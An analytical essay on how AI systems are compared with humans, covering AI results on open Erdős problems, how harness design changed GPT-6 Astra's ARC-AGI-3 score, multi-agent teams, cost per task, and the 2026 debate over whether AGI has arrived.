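### Open problems in mathematics

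An open problem is one that nobody is known to have solved, sometimes despite decades of work, and any correct proof counts as a solution. Testing AI on open problems therefore compares it with a whole research community, in which some people work together and others work separately.

How much it means for AI to solve an open problem depends on how hard people had tried to solve it. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, writes in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) that AI solved many obscure ones, often by simple modifications of known methods. But he regards AI's solutions to three well-known ones as a watershed, because many mathematicians had written papers on them. One was the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

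A problem can also be listed as open when it has already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing solutions he did not know about.

The evidence was stronger by August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten new results with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but did not say how many. Ten successes in twenty attempts would suggest much greater ability than ten in a thousand.

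Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark to count the problems AI fails to solve as well as those it solves. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at about $10,000 per solution, and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, but the total cost was over $220,000.

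One of the five was a question that Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it need not be, because the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if n is large enough.

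Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the benchmark's scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if it relies on known results missing from Lean's mathematical library. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often treat such a result as a final answer. OpenAI has not disclosed how many attempts failed, what they cost or how much human guidance the model received, as eWeek points out, so its ten August results provide no success rate to compare with Astra's 3%.

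In the autumn of 2026, AI also contributed to results on some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which people had already tried hard to solve. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, and mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

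These successes still depended heavily on the mathematical community that AI was outdoing. Models learn from mathematicians' published work, and Adamczewski and Bloom also gave theirs a library of 476,000 papers to search. Mathematicians also increasingly use AI. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. It is therefore becoming harder to compare AI with a research community that works without it.

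### Why beating everyone on one problem is not beating them overall

A list of open problems contains only problems that people have failed to solve. People therefore score zero on it, and an AI can only tie or win. The list leaves out problems that people have solved and the AI could not.

Suppose that mathematicians and an AI attempt the same 100 problems, and each side solves 60, including 45 that both solve. The two sides are equally good overall, and each solves 15 of the 40 problems that the other failed to solve. The AI would look superhuman if we counted only the 40 that the mathematicians missed.

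Similarly, at the 2025 ICPC, Gemini solved Problem C, which none of the 139 human teams solved. But the St. Petersburg team solved the other 11 problems, including the two that Gemini missed, and would have finished ahead of it. In the FrontierMath competition, by contrast, o4-mini scored higher than the average team but solved no problem that all the teams had missed.

Problems that people have already solved introduce the opposite bias. First Proof, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, uses questions from mathematicians' own research that they had answered but not yet published, so the human score is 100% from the start. In the second round, four AI systems attempted ten such problems. For seven of the problems, an expert referee gave at least one system's solution a passing grade. An unbiased comparison would need problems chosen without knowing whether people or AI could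 solve them.

Even a fair win in mathematics would not show how AI compares with people at other work. Erdős was famous for the questions he asked as well as the theorems he proved, but these benchmarks supply the questions, so they don't test the ability to ask them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests of everyday work.

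None of these comparisons measured one person and an interacting team on the same problems under the same conditions as the AI.

| Comparison | AI result | Individual baseline | Team baseline | What was unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath competition, 2025 | 22% | None | 19% for the average team, 35% for all eight pooled | Teams lacked some specialists and competed for points, not the number of problems solved |
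| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI 12 of 12, Google 10 of 12 | None | 11 of 12 for the best team | Each team shared one computer; OpenAI used several models |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Ten pooled bots, 0.26 points behind | Four of ten professionals beat every bot | Ten professionals, pooled | Metaculus picked the ten best bots from a field of 274 |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Top system not distinguishable from the human baseline | None | Median of superforecasters | Human forecasts dated from 2024, with little discussion or updating |
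| Microsoft diagnosis study, 2025 | 78.6% for one model, up to 85.5% for the simulated panel | 20% | None | Doctors had no colleagues or references |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | 2 of 68 | None | 0 of 68 for the research community | Bloom chose only problems that people had not solved; the AI could use their published work |
| OpenAI's announcement, August 2026 | Ten open problems solved | None | None of the ten solved by the research community | OpenAI announced its successes but not the number of problems it had tried |

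## What counts as one AI system?

The AI side of these contests varied as much as the human side. Metaculus pooled ten bots, OpenAI used two models at the ICPC, and Microsoft had one model play five roles in a medical panel. "The AI" can mean anything from one model answering once to everything a company has built, and each version has a rough human counterpart.

| What counts as the AI | Example | Closest human counterpart |
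|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | o4-mini in the FrontierMath competition | One person, one try |
| A model with a harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | One person with a notebook or computer |
| The best of many attempts | A pass@k score | A nominal group |
| Many copies working together | Anthropic's search of DNA databases | An interacting team |
| Several different models | OpenAI's entry at the ICPC | A team of specialists |
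| All of a company's systems | OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem | An organization |

Some forecasting questions about AGI require a single system, but someone still has to decide what counts as part of that system. On ARC-AGI-3, that decision changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on private games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The harnesses differed mainly in how much they let Astra remember from one move to the next.

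A language model retains nothing between requests except what the harness sends back to it, and in ARC-AGI-3 a model needs many requests to finish a game. Models like Astra also produce reasoning before they act that outsiders cannot read. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It lets the model write notes to carry forward but does not keep this private reasoning. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long (compaction).

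OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the official harness, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh at every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it could no longer see the oldest moves either. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with this setup. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

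Astra's scores show the same pattern at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. These are four of the six levels ARC Prize tested:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
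| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Each of the two headline scores is the best from six effort levels, and they come from different levels. The choice of level hardly matters with the adapter, because every score was at least 96.7%. With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps.

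Keeping the reasoning also saved money. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with the adapter. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The 115% cap on each level's score hides most of this lead. Without the cap, finishing a level in half the baseline number of actions would earn 400%. The organization found that once the best models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

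Neither harness puts Astra in the same position as the human players. The players had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The standard harness provides a scratch pad and prevents that kind of memory. The adapter is closer to the human conditions, so 99.9% is the better figure for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal equipment. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

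The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its title. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's test, and it scored only 38.3%, though on different games. Astra needed both these memory features and its greater ability to reach 99.9%. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% is just as misleading, because the 7.8% comes from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

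### The latest scores

By December 2026, the choice of harness also determined which model ranked first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **81.2%** | 97.7% (presumably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
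| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Fable 5.2's second score is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. It also lists 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, presumably also with the adapter. Readers could easily compare these scores with older ones in the same column, such as Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in July, before ARC Prize began reporting adapter results. Part of the apparent progress since then is due to the change in test conditions.

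With the adapter, the top models now score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. With the standard harness, their scores still span more than 30 points, but some of that spread may reflect how well each model takes notes.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind prefer to test the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose how their products work inside, and outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to what users get. The human brain, too, contains many systems with different functions. On this view, 99.9% is the natural score for Astra, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products.

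They admit that their calculator comparison has a drawback, because it makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the harness around it. Giving the human players the same tools would make the comparison fairer, but ARC Prize did not do this when it tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight guards and track patrols. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

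A harness can also contain its designer's intelligence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-crafted harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an extreme case, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which has as much human intelligence built in as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on the official test.

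It matters whether a harness is general or built for a particular test. Memory that helps with any long task is reasonably part of the AI, much as a person's memory is part of the person, but a strategy written for a particular game is the programmer's contribution. To tell which kind a harness is, researchers can try it unchanged on games its designers have never seen.

Harnesses from outside companies are harder to judge. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test. Strands used its general-purpose harness, which counts in its favor. But the score is the vendor's own, and it almost certainly comes from the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

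### Many attempts and several models

An AI can also improve its score by making more attempts at each task. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024 (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The score rose from 76% to 88%, but the second test used 172 times as much computing, and only the first score qualified for the public leaderboard. The 88% score might be better for judging whether o3 could solve a puzzle at all, but a comparison with a person who has one or two tries should use a score with few samples.

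Models can also share work without running at the same time. Agno, another maker of agent software, gave a small Gemini model lessons from GPT-5.6. The small model's score on ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 37.3 to 96.4, and it used a third as many tokens. If the lessons came from the same games, the small model was like a player who had read a guide. Its new score measures what the two models can do together, and can't be compared with the scores of people seeing a game for the first time.

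The same problem arises with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The AGI Society points out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's models can do collectively, but it does not show that Astra could have found the proof itself, so it does not support the claim that Astra is an AGI.

If a company could combine its systems' best results, it could meet almost any definition of AGI with a collection of specialists, each excellent at one thing. Such a composite AI would have the same weakness as a composite human baseline. A fairer rule would count several models as one system only if a user can give the collection a new task and the collection assigns the work among its models without human help. A collection that needs an engineer to choose the model for each task would not count as one system, because a person is supplying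 part of the generality.

### Many copies of one model

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could do unrelated jobs or collaborate as people do. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

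This description requires each copy to match an outstanding individual and the copies together to match a country. A company could meet the first standard but fall well short of the second if it could afford only a few copies, or if the copies coordinated badly.

A million copies also know less than a million different experts. They have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging

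n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. For 950 copies and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 10. For a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2. Amodei suggests training some groups of copies for particular tasks, which would probably lower the correlation.

Correlated errors matter less when copies divide up a search, because each looks in a different place. In 2026, Anthropic tried this with about 950 Claude agents, which spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person if an agent works at human speed. But if one copy would fail to recognize an interesting enzyme, the others probably would too.

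It is also unclear how much the agents contributed to the discovery. CNN reported in October 2026 that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the "system" that made the discovery included some of Anthropic's scientists.

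### When teams of agents beat one agent

Teams of agents do best on work that splits into separate parts. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic compared one Claude Opus 4 agent with a team in which Opus 4 directed several copies of a smaller model. The team did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, such as finding the board members of a long list of companies. But such teams typically use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On a related test of web searching, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from working together.

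*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and comparable token budgets. On financial analysis, which agents could divide up, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The financial task resembles checking a hospital's plans in ten specialist fields, while the planning task resembles fixing ten faults in sequence. Teams also helped less where a single agent was already fairly successful.

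A team's performance also depends on how it makes decisions. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) tested teams of small language models on questions about common sense, strategy, social situations and hate speech. In flat teams, three to seven agents answered separately, read one another's answers, revised their own and then voted. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions and could overrule the majority. Flat teams were more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by about 5 points on average, though the difference was clear only for common sense and strategy. Giving the agents different ages, ethnicities and occupations to imitate slightly lowered their accuracy, perhaps because a persona adds no knowledge. The experiment compared teams only with other teams, so it does not show whether either kind would beat one agent.

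The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is weaker. The community leaderboard includes DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles share files and build a working model of each game. It scored 38.1% on the public games in May 2026, at a cost of $18,000. OpenClaw, an agent with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2% for $2,912 that month, but another entry reached 63.1% for $4,788. ARC Prize does not normally verify these scores, and the entries may use different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of teamwork.

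*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 ARC Prize competition system that runs on limited hardware without internet access. For ARC-AGI-2, independent agents write and test programs to solve a puzzle, and a "refiner" inspects their work and revises the answers. The system scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component, so it is hard to say how much of the score is due to the team of agents, and even harder to attribute it to the underlying model.

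### What should be equal when AI faces people?

The number of agents is a poor measure of what an AI contributes to a task, so it is a weak basis for matching an AI team with a human team of the same size. Microsoft's medical panel could count as one model or five doctors, and a developer can merge two agents into one by rewriting their instructions. Headcount is more meaningful for people, who each bring their own knowledge and a limited number of hours.

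Comparing by elapsed time is easier to define, and it suits emergencies and contests. It favors whichever side can put more workers on the job at once, which is usually the AI. Comparing at equal spending helps an employer see what else the same money could buy, and it can mean comparing one AI with a whole team.

On ARC-AGI-3, for example, human players cost ARC Prize $115 a session, or $12.78 per game, before bonuses. They succeeded in 42% of their attempts at the public games, so the $5 bonus for completing a game added an average of about $2.12, bringing the cost per attempt to about $14.90. Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817. ARC Prize tests commercial models on only some of its 110 private games, so Astra cost more than $171 per game.

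- **One person against one Astra.** The person completes 42% of the games and Astra completes nearly all of them.
- **Equal money.** For $171, ARC Prize could pay about eleven people to try each game separately. If their chances are independent, at least one will complete a game of average difficulty more than 99% of the time. On the hardest public game, which 2 of 14 people completed, the figure is about 82%.
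- **Cost per completed game.** People cost about $35 for each success, so Astra was at least five times as expensive.

The eleven people would be a nominal group, and the example counts a game as solved if any of them solves it. A real team of eleven might do better or worse. The private games may also differ in difficulty from the public ones. ARC Prize has been inconsistent about this. Its technical paper describes the public games as easier, but its testing policy describes them as harder than the set used for commercial models. The human figure leaves out the cost of recruiting people and running a testing center, and the AI figure does not separately count the cost of training Astra.

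People have a much larger advantage when the comparison is based on energy. ARC Prize assumes that a brain uses 20 watts, or about 0.0033 kilowatt-hours per game, which would cost 0.067 cents. It considers this a closer comparison with AI than the participants' fees. But Astra's cost is a retail price that also covers chips, buildings and staff, so comparing it with the cost of the brain's energy alone overstates people's advantage. Even if only 1% of the $171 went on electricity, at ARC Prize's assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Astra would have used about 8.6 kilowatt-hours per game, some 2,600 times as much as the brain.

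Testers should compare an AI team with a human team when the claim is that AI can replace a department or a laboratory. To test a claim that one AI matches one person, they should use a single system that runs without human help and report what it cost. Many copies may still count as one system under that rule, but if they outperformed one person, the result would reflect the budget as much as intelligence.

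## Has AGI been achieved, and which choices change the answer?

AI has met the loosest current definitions of AGI since about 2023, but as of December 2026 it still falls well short of the strictest. Most public claims about AGI lie between these extremes and don't define the term, so people who agree about what the latest models can do may still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

### The case that AGI has arrived

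Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 claim on breadth. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this task demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", so a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People, by contrast, can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music. In language models, he says, linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated, and users can make an open-ended range of requests.

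Morris and colleagues gave the best reply in 2023, which was that a model also has to do its tasks well. Models have become far more reliable since then, so the reply is now weaker. But users can still ask for many things that no model does adequately.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also answered yes in a 2026 essay in *Nature*. They argue that an AI need not be expert in everything to count as AGI, because no individual human is.

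Greg Brockman's claim was about GPT-6 Astra or a model released around the same time. At the launch briefing on September 3, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He pointed to Astra's skill at operating a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was less sure which model it would be, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He added that OpenAI had once expected AGI to be a moment everyone would recognize,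 but it had not turned out that way.

None of this is a measurement. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) points out that a claim that an era has begun is harder to refute than a claim that a system has passed a test.

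OpenAI has a second definition of AGI besides the one in its Charter. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives it as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

On September 6, Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had trained it on, according to Fortune (2026). He had deleted an earlier post that said 300,000. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips. This is a good reason not to rely on Huang's word, but it does not show that he is wrong. A bigger problem is that Huang had already made a claim about AGI on Lex Fridman's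 podcast in March, as discussed in an earlier Fortune article (2026). Without a definition, it is hard to tell what he thinks Astra added.

The consultancy Forrester says yes, based on a definition it published in August 2025, a year before Astra. It defined AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the first of four stages. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote its own software libraries and improved its methods, though Forrester notes that it loses what it learned when the run ends. Forrester rates collaboration as the weakest of the three abilities, because current models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months as a colleague would.

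Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria in advance, but its first stage requires only software that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Under most other definitions, that would be narrow AI, and OpenAI's Charter requires high autonomy.

### The case that it has not

ARC Prize, which produced the most striking evidence for Astra, declined to call it AGI. It says that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a very specific part of intelligence. He said he was very confident that somebody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

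Some critics doubt the scores themselves. Independent researchers warn that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimization, according to Live Science's October article *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Prompt optimization is unlikely to explain Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, because the model achieved that score on private games with ARC Prize's standard harness.

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks invention is the main thing still missing. Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, but someone else designed the game and its goal. Bauschard describes a related test from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. A system that passed would be extraordinary, but failing would not show that an AI is less intelligent than an ordinary person, because hardly anyone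 other than Einstein could have passed.

Goertzel, who has tried Astra, told Musser that it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do, and that it lacks a creative spark. However, Goertzel has spent decades in AI research, so a system that can do what he does, and faster, is well above the human average at that kind of work. Bach sets an even higher standard: a system that is more compact than a person, has read far less and still reasons much better. By definition, no human meets that standard, so it is a poor test of whether AI has matched us.

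In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was more positive than usual. He called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for years. But he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world, and the best results where a computer can check the answer. He applied the same argument to the large collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, writing in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the unreleased model behind them could be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software "with no generality whatsoever". The results described earlier support his view that models do best where a computer can check the answer, since METR found slower progress on other work. They do not support the idea of no generality at all, because models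 that are strong in mathematics have also improved at puzzles, forecasting and computer use.

The most detailed case for "not yet" comes from Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, which he wrote a few months before Astra. He argues that AI is superhuman at some mental tasks but worse than almost all humans at others. His examples include:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
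- finding its way around a website or piloting a drone
- running a vending machine when a customer is trying to cheat it
- learning from experience over more than about a week

Some of this is out of date. Models have become much better at using websites, for instance. But at least one later report fits Todd's pattern. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran alone. The AI fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. The shop must have opened with a model older than Astra, so Astra might have done better.

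A common response to lists like Todd's is that the intelligence is already there and developers only need to build the right software around it. Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in basic skills, and that even if they aren't, nobody has built that software, so we don't have AGI yet. This is a good answer to claims about what a model could do in principle, but it doesn't apply to memory features that already exist, such as those in OpenAI's products. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that whether a system remembers things in its own network or writes them on a scratchpad is a detail.

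Two other objections are weaker. Huxiu argues that the dispute itself proves AGI has not arrived, because nobody would argue if AI had crossed the threshold. But people can agree on all the test results and still disagree about where the threshold is. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs recommends the philosopher Edward Feser's essay "No, AI does not have human-level intelligence", saying it shows that academics who claim AGI has been achieved define intelligence too loosely. That may be a problem for claims about the nature of machine minds, but it hardly affects definitions based only on what a system can do.

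Johnson's position differs from all of these. She does not believe that Astra is AGI because, in her view, no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The term in general has no stable definition, but some individual definitions are clear enough to apply.

### Does an AI need to be expert in everything?

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require expertise in everything, because people are generally intelligent and no person is expert in everything. Both premises are true and the argument is valid, so it refutes any definition that requires expertise in every field and also claims to describe one person's intelligence. Only a group of people could meet that standard.

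However, the argument doesn't show that AI has reached AGI. It removes one requirement but doesn't settle what the others are. An AI might not need to be both an expert lawyer and an expert surgeon, but it might still need the abilities that nearly all adults share. It's normal for a lawyer to be unable to perform surgery, but one who couldn't remember anything from the day before would need medical help. When people say that AI has humanlike gaps, it matters whether it lacks specialist expertise or one of these shared abilities.

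We can separate the two by asking what share of adults can do a task without special training. Suppose an AI fails at 100 tasks. The failures are weak evidence about whether it has general intelligence if fewer than 5% of adults can do each task, but if 95% can, the AI lacks something that almost everyone has. Todd's list and Walsh's bet about an eight-year-old both concern tasks that almost everyone can do, so the argument from expertise does not rebut them.

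People can also learn skills they lack. The lawyer could go to medical school and might become a competent surgeon in ten or fifteen years. A model that retains nothing after a session can't do this, however much it already knows. Hendrycks and Chollet would both make this point, because they put learning at or near the center of their definitions. Chen and colleagues' best response is that a developer can train the next model on what the last one lacked. AI can improve this way, but the developer decides what the model should learn, whereas a person can decide to study medicine.

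Todd makes the more practical objection that employers hire specialists, not random people. This is true, but it concerns employment rather than general intelligence. An AI can match one person's general intelligence without being able to replace every specialist, just as no employee could replace all of their colleagues. Chen and colleagues' argument therefore supports comparing AI with an individual when judging whether it has human-level intelligence. It doesn't support claims that AI can replace a workforce, which should be tested by comparing AI with that workforce.

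### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have suggested for AGI over the years. Astra's scores varied widely:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Exceptionally hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
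| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating work tasks | 41.4% |

Without human scores on the same tasks, these percentages do not show which of the six Astra does at human level.

The comparison is most useful for showing where evidence is missing. For two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. The evidence for Astra covers reasoning, software, science and professional work, so it also does not directly address proposals that involve a body, such as the coffee test and the Robot Student Test, in which a robot would study at a university alongside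 human students. The AGI Society notes that Astra has not been directly tested on other dimensions of intelligence either.

A lack of results on a test doesn't show that a system would fail it. Astra, for example, would probably do well at Turing's game, since earlier models did. But showing that a system is *general* requires results from many kinds of task, and most of the results so far come from only a few kinds.

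The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed in December 2024 that an AI able to do eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. They say that the list has four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient humans. Going by the order in which they list them, these are:

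| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow the plot and jokes of a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

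An AI that could do all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four to pass. Only one of those four is about checking proofs, so it would also have to write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. Very few people have ever done any of these three, and it is hard to think of anyone who could do eight of the ten tasks. Forrester and a reader of the original post both object that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. They are right that the pass mark is far above what one ordinary person could do. Because it is so high, failing would be only weak evidence that an AI is not AGI, though passing would be strong evidence that it is.

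Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and then answered Huang with the ten tasks. But Marcus had published the tasks long before Astra, and Astra has not met Hendrycks and colleagues' definition either.

The rules on what counts as one AI are sensible. They don't count ten completely separate systems as one AI, but they allow some tailoring for each task, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Such tailoring resembles the training a person would need before writing a screenplay.

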